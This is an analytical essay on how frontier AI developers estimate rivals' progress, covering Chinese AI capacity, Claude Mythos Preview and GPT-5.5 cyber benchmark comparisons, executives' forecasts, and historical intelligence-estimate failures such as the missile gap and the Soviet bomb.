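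Electricity is her clearest example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power can't make up for a Chinese AI developer's shortage of advanced chips. She acknowledges that cheap electricity makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but because of the shortage she doubts that a temporary American slowdown would turn China's surplus into a lead.

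Her argument about data is based on how developers train models. Chinese and American companies pretrain on much the same internet, of which only about 1.1 percent is in Chinese, and large Chinese platforms don't share their content. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training, the later stage in which a developer teaches a model particular skills, took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024, and projects that this share will reach 55 percent by late 2026. Post-training needs specialised data, and the Chinese industry that produces it is still young.

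On talent, Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have fewer chips to offer for experiments. These figures are good evidence against a mass return of established researchers. They are weaker evidence about new graduates, and 80,000 Hours reports that more and more of China's top researchers are staying in China to work.

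Qian's examples support her claim that people use bad arguments for China's strength, but they don't show that a lead of several months is safe. Chinese developers have kept roughly the same distance from the American frontier for years with far less computing power, so they have improved about as fast as the leaders and would gain on them if the leaders alone slowed down. That could still be a reason to worry even if all her corrections about electricity and data are right.

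Her argument matters for developers because Amodei ties the size of a slowdown to the lead over China. If developers overrated China, they would leave themselves less time for safety work.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

In March 2026, a draft announcement of Anthropic's next model leaked. Fortune (2026) reported that the draft described the model as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic could compare it with rivals' released models but could not test those still in development, so it had no good way of knowing whether the claim was true of "any other AI model".

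Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave access to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their software. Axios (2026) reported that Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release models with similar powers in six to 18 months, between October 2026 and October 2027. It also cited a source who said OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for a small set of companies.

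OpenAI released GPT-5.5 within four weeks. By 5 May, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had reported that it did almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack. At the event the article covered, Amodei guessed that other American developers were one to three months behind, far less than Graham's six to 18 months. The two men may have been estimating different things, since Graham was speaking of models with Mythos's particular powers and Amodei of rivals in general. Anthropic may also have revised its view after seeing GPT-5.5, in which case it learned of its rival's progress at the same time as everyone else.

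How close GPT-5.5 came is still in dispute. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June, reached very different answers.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's simulated network attack, first comparison | 3 of 10 attempts completed | 2 of 10 |
| The same attack, with a later version of Mythos | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
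| UK AISI's second, harder attack, with the later version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| CyberGym | 83.1% | 81.8% |
| Months ahead of the trend in cyber tests, according to *How good is Mythos?* | 0.75 | 1.36 |
| Months ahead of the trend in exploit development, according to Epoch AI | 7 | 3 |

Part of the confusion arose because Mythos Preview had two versions. Some testers had used an early internal version, which was very close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger, and UK AISI's later results reflect this. An OpenAI manager who relied on a comparison with the early version would have concluded that the companies were level.

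Ten attempts per model is a small sample, though. If two equally good models made ten attempts each at the network attack and succeeded nine times in total, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37 percent of the time. The later result is suggestive, and the result on the harder attack points the same way, but neither is conclusive alone.

The two analyses disagree most clearly about CyberGym. This benchmark gives a model descriptions of 1,507 past software vulnerabilities and asks it to write code that triggers each one. *How good is Mythos?* treats it as a good test on which models can still improve, and considers the two models' nearly equal scores the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated. About 5 percent of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right vulnerability, and Epoch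 AI suspects that unclear instructions lower the highest achievable score further. If Epoch AI is right, the two models scored about the same because the test could no longer separate them.

Epoch AI has the better of this argument, I think, because newer and harder tests do separate them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a version of its Epoch Capabilities Index for cyber skills. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit development, the ability to turn a known weakness into a working attack. One of the newer ones, ExploitGym, has 898 real vulnerabilities and counts a success only if the model runs code of its own choosing on the target. Epoch AI's 90 percent intervals are 3 to 13 months ahead of trend for Mythos and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5, so the size of the difference between the two models remains quite uncertain.

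These estimates provide a rough check on Graham's forecast. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a developer on the trend line would reach its level in early November 2026. OpenAI, running three months ahead of the trend, would get there in early August, four months after Mythos appeared. Graham's range therefore looks reasonable for an average frontier developer but too long for OpenAI, the rival he most needed to judge correctly, and on CyberGym his forecast proved wrong within a month.

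Other companies were further behind. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to complete an attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 percent of runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark never succeeded. Differences like these are lost when "other AI companies" are given a single number of months.

The leaked draft's claim about cyber capabilities in general is harder to support. An attack also requires finding a weakness, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos was at this than earlier models. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations rose to 262 percent above the 2025 baseline in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in usage credits, so people were also searching much harder. In curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false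 alarms.

There was a similar argument about Mythos's general capability. Anthropic's version of the ECI put the model five to seven months ahead of the trend for Claude models. *How good is Mythos?* estimated its score on Epoch AI's public index and found it only about one month ahead when compared with every company's models. Naam similarly argued that Claude had gone from behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. According to thezvi in *Claude Mythos #3*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's comparison was meaningful. thezvi thought it was, but preferred to compare Mythos with earlier Claude models, because an index on which those models underperformed would presumably underrate Mythos too.

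The industry-wide comparison suggests that Anthropic had only a small lead in April. The comparison with earlier Claude models suggests that Anthropic was improving faster than before, which would have been more useful to a rival trying to predict where it would be by the autumn.

### Amodei's forecast for China

At the same event in May, Amodei put Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months behind". He concluded that the world had about that long to fix the tens of thousands of vulnerabilities that Mythos had found. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities* quotes him saying "the Chinese models will catch up by that time". His estimate implies that they would catch up between November 2026 and May 2027.

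He used how far Chinese models had been behind to predict how long they would take to catch up. That is especially doubtful here because Mythos had jumped ahead of the trend in the skill he was worried about. If the trend reached Mythos's level in early November 2026, and Chinese models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills, as UK AISI found, they would match Mythos between March and June 2027.

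| Source of the estimate | When a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Jie Tang, co-founder of Z.ai, in June 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| Amodei, in May 2026 | November 2026 to May 2027 |
| scaling01's trend line for general capability | March 2027 |
| Epoch AI's trend in exploit development plus UK AISI's lag | March to June 2027 |

ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* records the forecast Tang made to Elon Musk on X. Tang had an obvious reason to be optimistic about Chinese models.

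Some headlines suggested that Chinese developers had already caught up. In June 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* relayed a Wall Street Journal report about GLM-5.2. The researchers behind the story had claimed only that the model matched Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios and trailed American models elsewhere.

The Chinese models also did well in a test that A Security, an Israeli company, published in November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the company built web applications with 14 planted vulnerabilities each, which no model could have seen in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of them (13 of 14) in every run and GLM 5.3 found 86 percent (12 of 14), so the margin at the top was small. These results matched or beat those of five models from Google, OpenAI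 and xAI. The company didn't test any Anthropic model, and it gave every model the same 100 leads to work through, so the test is a poor guide to whether a model could do what Mythos did with browsers and operating systems.

Neither result shows a Chinese model matching Mythos at exploit development. Epoch AI's October estimate is more informative. It put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind on cyber skills, which corresponds to March or April, within weeks of Mythos's launch. But the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the Chinese models had reached Mythos's level or only the level just before it.

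Since then, Chinese developers have had a harder time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the American government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies abroad, and that Z.ai allegedly delayed releases as a result. American companies also made their models harder to copy. Amodei's forecast had not failed by early December, a month into its window. It now looks more likely to come true late in that window than early, and Tang's forecast looks likely to fail.

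If Chinese models arrive later than Amodei expects, he will have overrated them. That mistake would do little harm to people repairing software, who would finish with time to spare, but it could do more harm in the debate over how far to slow down.

### Anthropic's investor deck of 2023

In early 2023, Anthropic was seeking $300 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion. It told investors that AI models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". AIwire (2023) quotes the passage from TechCrunch, which had obtained the investor documents.

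If "anyone" means every other company, including those already near the frontier, the prediction has done badly so far, because whoever had the best model in 2025 did not get out of reach in 2026. Google and OpenAI were roughly level at the end of 2025. Anthropic was narrowly ahead by some measures in April 2026, and in late November its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, according to Tom's Hardware. Models from OpenAI, Google and Meta scored between it and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had 47. A few days later thezvi, in *AI #197*, named OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model, though he found it worse than its predecessors in some practical ways and mostly kept using a Claude model.

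The deck may have meant only that newcomers would be unable to catch up with an established group. That claim has held up better, since Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, both founded in 2023, have come within months of the frontier but neither has led it. But investors reading the deck would probably not have guessed that "anyone" excluded OpenAI.

The prediction can't be settled yet, because the cycles after the 2025 and 2026 models have barely begun. Its reasoning could still be right. If models speed up the research that produces the next models, a small lead could grow with each generation. The recent acceleration in Anthropic's scores is some evidence that this speed-up has started. But a lead becomes permanent only if the leader speeds up more than its rivals, and that evidence covers only Anthropic.

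For now I would grade the strong reading as mostly wrong and the weak one as plausible but unproven.

 The deck's likely error was to overrate how long a lead lasts, which means underrating the followers.

### Why these cases are a poor sample

Several of the errors above run in that direction. Dean underrated OpenAI, Schmidt underrated China, and Graham's range was probably too long for OpenAI. But public cases would give the impression that leaders habitually underestimate those behind them even if the errors were evenly balanced, because people remember surprises. Journalists look for whoever said a follower couldn't catch up when it unexpectedly does, but they have no story to report when a company correctly expects a rival to stay behind.

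Suppose developers made 20 bad judgements, ten that underrated a rival and ten that overrated one. If the public heard about eight of the underestimates and two of the overestimates, 80 percent of the known errors would be underestimates, even though developers had underrated rivals no more often than they had overrated them.

The judgements that would answer this question are secret. A developer's planners presumably write down what they expect from each rival and when, and probably revise it every few weeks. Outsiders see a memo if someone leaks it, and employees have more reason to leak an alarm than a routine assessment that little has changed. The two code reds therefore show how Google and OpenAI behaved when they were worried, but may be a poor guide to how well they judge rivals in an ordinary month.

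Executives' public statements also have to serve other purposes. A start-up raising money wants investors to believe that leads over rivals last, while a company that wants export controls has reason to say that China is close enough to be dangerous but far enough behind for the controls to be working. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes chips rather than frontier models, has said that China is "nanoseconds" behind. As 80,000 Hours points out, he proposes to respond by selling China more Nvidia chips. An executive could say any of these things while privately holding an accurate estimate.

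A developer's judgement of a rival can also prove wrong because the developer acted on it. Google and OpenAI each sped up their work after declaring a code red, which may have prevented the losses they feared. OpenAI also said it would bring releases forward in response to DeepSeek, which would have helped it keep its lead. Anyone who judges these alarms by what happened next will count some of the useful ones as mistakes.

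## What do intelligence failures show about judging a hidden programme?

Governments also judge their rivals in secret, but the United States has declassified many of its analysts' estimates of German and Soviet weapons, so historians can compare them with what those countries had. Like a frontier developer's planners, the analysts could not inspect the programmes they were judging. They relied on evidence from supplies, buildings, tests and chance reports, and made both large overestimates and large underestimates.

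### Germany's bomb and Stalin's

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory of the American atomic bomb project, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German project and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. He was right about their knowledge, but at about that time the Germans, unlike the Americans, decided against trying to build a bomb. They had concluded that it would take an immense effort they could hardly spare, and that the Americans were very unlikely to manage it either.

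By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress, because its leading physicist, Werner Heisenberg, was too easy to keep track of and nobody seemed to be building factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, would not accept this as final while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies, captured German papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, calling them "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons.

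*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) counts this effort as a success, and by the end it was one. Still, the fear had lasted more than two years, and Groves had little reason to give it up early because overrating Germany helped keep his own project urgent.

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union. In October 1946 it expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that further analysis made the estimate more precise but less accurate. By July 1948 the office considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most probable. It repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

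Most of the error came from underestimating the Soviet Union's uranium supply. Geologists knew of no high-grade ore there, and the Americans and British had bought up supplies elsewhere. Then an engineer in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making 30 tons of very pure calcium a month for the Soviets. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for that much pure calcium was making uranium metal, and there was enough to make as much as 60 tons of uranium a month.

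The analysts saw that this pointed to two large reactors, but they set the idea aside because the reactors would have needed more ore than they thought the Soviets had. The ore figure was the weaker evidence because it came from pre-war surveys. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals that the analysts did not know about. The analysts did have some other grounds for expecting delay. Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* reproduces a CIA memorandum reporting that the Soviet leadership had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947.

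Steury also blames the analysts for using the American project as a timetable, but the dates don't really support him. The Americans took 31 months to get from their first working reactor, in December 1942, to their first test. The Soviets started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. In June 1947 the CIA's analysts assumed that the Soviets had only just reached the reactor stage, added the American interval and got January 1950, about four months after the actual test. But they treated that date as the worst case and moved their best guess to 1953. The close match between the two intervals may be partly luck, since spying saved the Soviets time and poor ore delayed them, but the analysts' correction for ore caused far more error than the timetable did.

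Houghton traces the failure to organisation. After 1945 the United States dismantled the service that had studied the German bomb, and its leaders assumed they had years to build a replacement. Steury adds that none of the roughly 80 estimates the CIA office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb. People who think a danger is distant collect little information about it, so they find little that could change their minds.

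### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and put the satellite Sputnik into orbit. American politicians soon warned of a "missile gap". *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate reproduced by the State Department's Office of the Historian, ended the scare. The table compares it with earlier estimates and with the Air Force's dissent. The 1957 figure counts missiles the Soviets could have had, while the others count launchers.

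| Estimate | For mid-1961 | For mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agencies, December 1957 | 500 | – |
| Intelligence agencies, February 1960 | 140–200 | – |
| Air Force, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |
| Intelligence agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Later evidence, without the test range | 4 | 105–120 (October) |

Day's *Of myths and missiles* gives the true number as four, so the February 1960 estimate was 35 to 50 times too high.

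Howard Stoertz, a CIA official, explained the reasoning in a 1968 internal review, which the CIA (1970) later placed in its historical archive. Analysts could track Soviet test flights, so they knew that the missile worked. They had almost no evidence about how many the Soviets were deploying, but they could observe so little of the country that they reasonably decided this did not prove a lack of missiles. Defence planners wanted a number, so the analysts based an estimate on how many missiles the Soviets could build and how much the Soviets would value them.

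The Soviets had found the missile too cumbersome. The agencies later concluded that in about 1958 the Soviets had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller design. American analysts had correctly judged what the Soviets were able to do, but had assumed that they would do it.

British analysts made better estimates of Soviet ICBMs than the Americans did from much the same raw material, though they did poorly on medium-range missiles. In the spring of 1960 an American working group found that the Soviet test range was the only operational ICBM site, but the official American estimate had not changed substantially by the presidential election that November.

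The services' interests probably had some effect too. The Air Force, which wanted more bombers and missiles, often gave the highest figures, and the Army, which competed with it for money, often gave low ones. According to a fuller text of the September 1961 estimate from the Office of the Historian, the Air Force inferred the number of Soviet missiles partly from the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy.

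Better collection, mainly photographs from the first spy satellites, settled the matter. An October 1963 estimate, also published by the Office of the Historian, put the force at 105 to 120 launchers. That was within the range the agencies had forecast two years earlier for mid-1963, and less than half the Air Force's figure.

### The biological weapons that the West underrated

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) recounts that the Soviet government decided at about the same time to build a much larger one based on genetic engineering. In 1972 it signed the treaty banning such weapons, but it continued the programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's standard history, puts the number of people involved at 65,000.

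Western intelligence knew something of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but nobody outside understood its scale. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* warned the public about the programme in 1986. In a declassified assessment, CIA analysts judged that the Soviets were applying genetic engineering to new agents, but they did not know how this would affect Soviet plans for using them. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The American and British governments made their first joint protest about the programme in May 1990.

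Satellite images can show how many missile sites a country has, but not whether a fermenter is making vaccine or anthrax. Slides from CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, describe how the Soviets also hid their biological weapons programme behind layers of cover stories. They told outsiders that the institutes did civilian work, and told many employees that their research was defensive. At one institute with 4,200 staff, only 30 had clearance to know that the weapons were offensive.

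Western officials also had reasons to expect Soviet restraint. The United States had given up these weapons partly because it saw little military use for them, and a country with thousands of nuclear warheads seemed to need them even less. An American government in Moscow's place might well have reasoned this way, but Soviet leaders did not have to.

The Soviets also misjudged the United States, or at least misinformed their own people. KGB officers assured scientists at the institutes that the Americans were still running a secret programme. American agencies had helped to spread this idea. From about 1965 they fed the Soviets false information about biological weapons, and after Nixon's decision they added the claim that a secret programme continued. CISSM calls the operation "inconceivably stupid", but also says that it found no mention of it in the available Politburo papers, so it may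 have made no difference.

### The warnings Israel received in 1973

In the cases above, analysts mostly lacked the decisive fact. Israel's leaders had repeated warnings before Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October 1973.

Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. This assumption later became notorious as "the conception". The historian Uri Bar-Joseph shows in *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) that it was based on good evidence, much of it from Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser, who was spying for Israel. The assumption described Egyptian policy correctly until late 1972, when President Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. Marwan reported this change, but military intelligence kept the assumption.

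In the spring of 1973 Marwan and others warned Israel of an attack in May. Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, put his forces on alert, which cost tens of millions of dollars. Eli Zeira, who headed military intelligence, thought war was unlikely, and none came. Historians disagree about how seriously Egypt had planned to attack then. Either way, the episode strengthened Zeira's reputation and made the next alert harder to justify.

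On 25 September King Hussein of Jordan secretly visited Prime Minister Golda Meir and told her that the Syrian army had moved into attack positions. When she asked whether Syria would fight without Egypt, he said he thought the two would cooperate. Israeli military intelligence thought the Syrians might be preparing for an Israeli attack, because Israel had shot down about a dozen Syrian aircraft twelve days earlier. It mistook the Egyptian build-up for an exercise, as Egypt intended.

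Bar-Joseph also describes a test that Israel failed to use. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, but Zeira delayed switching them on because he feared the Egyptians would discover them. Other leaders believed the devices were working and found their silence reassuring.

Late on 5 October Marwan told the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, that the attack would come the next day. Meir's government took this warning seriously and called up reserves in the morning. But Israeli plans relied on about 48 hours' notice, and Marwan's message gave about ten.

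It is hard to say whether Israel had been discounting Marwan's warnings. He had supplied superb documents, but war had not come when he said it would, so a careful analyst might have trusted his account of Egypt's plans and doubted his dates. The analysts' treatment of the assumption is easier to criticise, because they used it to explain each new report and never counted a report as evidence against it.

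### Noise, mirror imaging or the people in charge?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) gives the best-known explanation of such failures. It distinguishes signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, the irrelevant and contradictory information that surrounds them. In September 1941 American codebreakers intercepted an order from Tokyo asking its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships were in each. The order's meaning was much less clear then than it is in hindsight, because Japanese officials were reporting on ships in many ports and the Americans had better reasons to expect attacks in Southeast Asia.

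The historian David Kahn objected in 1991 that no intercepted message had mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor. In his view, the Americans had too few signals, and better sorting would not have helped. His explanation also fits the missile gap, which ended when satellites provided new evidence. Wohlstetter's explanation fits Israel better, because signals were plentiful there and Egypt deliberately added misleading ones.

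False alarms do less harm when people can check them cheaply. The American system for detecting atomic explosions had raised 111 alerts with natural causes before it picked up the first Soviet test, according to the National Security Archive. After the 112th alert, aircraft collected more air samples and laboratories analysed them, so officials could learn more before deciding anything. Israel could have used its listening devices to check warnings in a similar way. Without them, its only safe response to a warning was to mobilise, which was very expensive.

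Richards Heuer, who spent decades at the CIA, put more of the blame on how people think. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) he argues that analysts form an expectation early, from poor evidence, and then fit later evidence to it. He also warns against mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival reasons and behaves as the analyst would. Compton did this when he supposed that Germany would build a bomb because it knew how, and American officials may have done it when they expected Soviet restraint over biological weapons.

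Mirror imaging is sometimes the best method available, however. Estimates of the Soviet bomb's timing based on American experience were quite accurate until analysts adjusted them for the supply of uranium ore. Mirror imaging tends to work for technical steps, where physics forces everyone to use similar methods, and to fail for decisions about what is worth building.

In his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision*, Richard Betts argued that reformers worried too much about analysts, because the decision makers who receive the analysis usually make the most serious mistakes. He also thought that some failures are inevitable, because evidence is often ambiguous until it is too late and each remedy creates another problem. If analysts raise the alarm more readily, false alarms multiply and leaders stop responding. If analysts always describe the worst case, leaders will either waste money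 or ignore them.

The evidence on who is usually to blame is mixed. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) shows that the CIA had told President Eisenhower about Soviet plans to go into space years before the launch that shocked the American public. In the biological case, specialists in Western governments took until 1989–91 to persuade their leaders that the programme was real and important. Even then, both governments preferred to settle the matter quietly and did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Those cases support Betts's view. But Israel's official inquiry put most of the blame on Zeira, Elazar and other officers, and cleared Meir. Eisenhower did not invent the missile figures either, although his planners had asked for them.

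### How often are analysts right?

Famous failures are a poor guide to how good intelligence analysts are, for the same reason that leaked memos are a poor guide to developers. To avoid this problem, David Mandel and Alan Barnes collected 1,514 forecasts from the reports of a Canadian government unit that studied the Middle East and Africa for *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014). The unit's analysts had attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts, which the researchers could compare with what happened.

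They measured discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't. Calibration is how closely the forecast percentages match what happens, so that events given an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. The analysts did very well on both. Their main fault was underconfidence, since events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

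That result suggests that intelligence analysts are not generally bad at their job. But many of the questions were fairly easy, and the analysts chose them. Most concerned politics in countries where diplomats and journalists could work. Only a few resembled estimating the size of a secret weapons programme, where a service may make one big judgement every few years and learn the answer a decade later. An analyst who is well calibrated over 1,500 ordinary questions can still be badly wrong about a more important one like this.

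Mandel and Barnes found that the underconfidence was greater for forecasts that mattered more to policy. A decision maker who receives a warning from such a unit with a likelihood of "perhaps 70 percent" should probably treat the likelihood as somewhat higher.

### Do the remedies work?

Heuer's own remedy was the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists every plausible explanation and every piece of evidence, marks whether each piece fits each explanation, and then prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. This is supposed to stop people from collecting support for a favourite. Here is a simplified version for Israel on 5 October 1973:

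| Evidence | Egypt is only holding an exercise | Egypt is about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Troops are massing at the Suez Canal | Fits | Fits |
| The army has brought up bridging equipment | Fits | Fits |
| The families of Soviet advisers are suddenly leaving | Conflicts | Fits |
| Egypt still lacks long-range bombers | Fits | Conflicts, if the conception is true |

The method is useful for showing that the troops and bridges don't favour either explanation, since both predict them. But each explanation then conflicts with one piece of evidence, so the result depends on whether the analyst still believes the conception. Heuer tells analysts to question such assumptions, but filling in the table doesn't do that.

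Counting the pieces of evidence that conflict with a hypothesis also ignores how strongly each one conflicts. Suppose an analyst thought war 10 percent likely, and that Soviet families were ten times as likely to leave before a war as before an exercise. Seeing the families leave should then raise the analyst's odds of war from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53 percent.

Experiments have given little support to the analysis of competing hypotheses. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Paul Lehner and colleagues, 2008) found that the method reduced bias only among people with no professional experience of analysis. *The "Analysis of Competing Hypotheses" in Intelligence Analysis* (Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel, 2019) randomly assigned 50 working analysts to use the method or to work as they liked. The group trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence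 that the method reduced bias was mixed, and the method may have made judgements less consistent.

In *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Dhami asked analysts to judge which of four invented tribes a person belonged to, using information that determined the correct probabilities. The group using Heuer's method was slightly less accurate than the other group. The researchers then cut the average error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 percent and averaging the results across analysts.

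These were small studies of short, artificial tasks. Heuer's method is meant for teams working on a problem for days or weeks, and it might do better there. Averaging removes mistakes that differ from one analyst to another, but it would not have corrected an assumption that nearly everybody in Israeli military intelligence shared.

Another remedy is to have a rival team review the evidence. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed panels of outside experts to examine the evidence on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic aims. The panel on aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became famous as Team B. It accused the CIA of mirror imaging, saying that American analysts thought nuclear war was unwinnable and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed.

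The complaint had some merit. An essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* concedes that the agency's judgements about Soviet intentions were "more often assumed" than explicit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a defence think tank, still praises the exercise for changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat. The Soviet Union was also building up its forces, adding about 500 warheads a year to its ICBMs in the mid-1970s, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008).

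Team B's own estimates were poor. According to Anne Hessing Cahn and John Prados in *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), it expected perhaps 500 Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984, but there were 235. It found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, but suggested that the Soviets might have deployed one anyway. In his essay in *Watching the Bear*, the former intelligence official Raymond Garthoff judged nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimate wrong. Soviet records also show that the Americans had considerably overrated the accuracy of Soviet missiles.

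The design made this likely. The organisers chose people for Pipes's panel who already took a darker view of Soviet aims, and they set up no panel to argue that the CIA was too alarmed. Team B replaced one assumption about Soviet thinking with another and treated missing evidence as a reason for worry. A fairer test would have had challengers on both sides make forecasts that could be scored later. The exercise shows that a biased challenge can make an estimate worse, but it is weak evidence on whether outside challenges help in general.

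### How far does the comparison with AI companies hold?

The missile gap is probably the closest parallel to an AI developer's problem of judging a rival's progress. The CIA knew that the Soviets could build missiles but not that they had chosen to wait. Likewise, a developer may know how many chips a rival has but not how many will go into one training run. Soviet leaders also encouraged the belief that they had many ICBMs, and an AI company that is raising money has a similar reason to exaggerate.

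Chip counts could also mislead developers, as estimates of uranium ore misled the CIA. If a Chinese model is better than its developer's known chips would predict, the chip count may be wrong. The CIA's analysts faced a similar conflict between input and output in 1947, and they trusted their estimate of the ore.

In other ways developers are much better placed. They sell their products to the public, so a rival can test a released model on the day it appears, whereas the CIA could not buy a Soviet missile. Most commercially important models come out within months, so a company can regularly check whether it judged a rival correctly. Logan Graham's forecast about when others would match Claude Mythos Preview met its first serious test in under a month, while analysts who underestimated the Soviet biological programme waited almost twenty years to learn of their mistake.

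Staff also move between AI companies, while only a handful of senior people left the Soviet weapons institutes for the West. Even new employees who keep a former employer's secrets know how its managers make decisions, whereas American analysts in the 1950s had to guess how Soviet managers made theirs. This movement should make mirror imaging less dangerous, because the companies are alike. It could also give them the same blind spots, so that they all overlook a rival that works differently.

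American intelligence agencies wrote down their estimates, with numbers and dates, and recorded dissents beside them, so anyone can now see that the Air Force's forecast for 1963 was wrong. AI developers may lack this advantage, as few outsiders know whether any of them keeps a similar record of its forecasts about rivals.

The parallel with the Soviet biological weapons programme is strongest for safeguards on internal models, which a rival can't test. To judge whether a competitor is careless with these models, a developer has to rely on leaks, departing employees and the competitor's own account. The West had roughly the same kinds of evidence about the Soviet programme before 1989.

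## Do people give too little weight to competitors and to outside advice?

Psychologists and economists can put hundreds of people through the same decision and change one thing at a time, whereas historians have a limited number of intelligence failures to study and can't rerun them. Some of these experiments concern competitor neglect, which means basing a decision on one's own abilities while giving too little thought to those of rivals. Others measure how far people change an estimate when someone offers a different one. Most of the participants were students or volunteers playing for small sums, so the results apply only loosely to people who run AI companies.

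### An experiment on market entry

Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo describe the best-known of these experiments in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999). People in groups of 12 to 16 decided simultaneously, without talking, whether to enter an imaginary market. They knew how many firms the market had room for. The best-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, and each additional entrant lost $10. People who stayed out neither gained nor lost money.

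In some rounds a random draw set the ranking. In others it depended on how well each person later did on puzzles or trivia questions. As long as the market was full, the entrants' combined profit was

profit = $50 − $10 × (number of entrants − capacity)

The entrants' combined profit averaged $16.87 a round when rank was random and −$1.56 when it depended on skill. That works out to 3.3 more entrants than the market had room for in the random rounds and 5.2 in the skill rounds. On average, nearly two more people therefore entered each round when rank depended on skill, although no more of them could win.

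The comparison between the two kinds of round is more informative than the small loss. Five surplus entrants bring the combined profit to zero, so players who cared only about their average winnings would keep entering until there were about that many. Entry came close to that number in the skill rounds but fell well short in the random rounds, perhaps because people dislike gambling. But the same people played both kinds of round, so a dislike of gambling can't explain why they entered more often when they expected a test.

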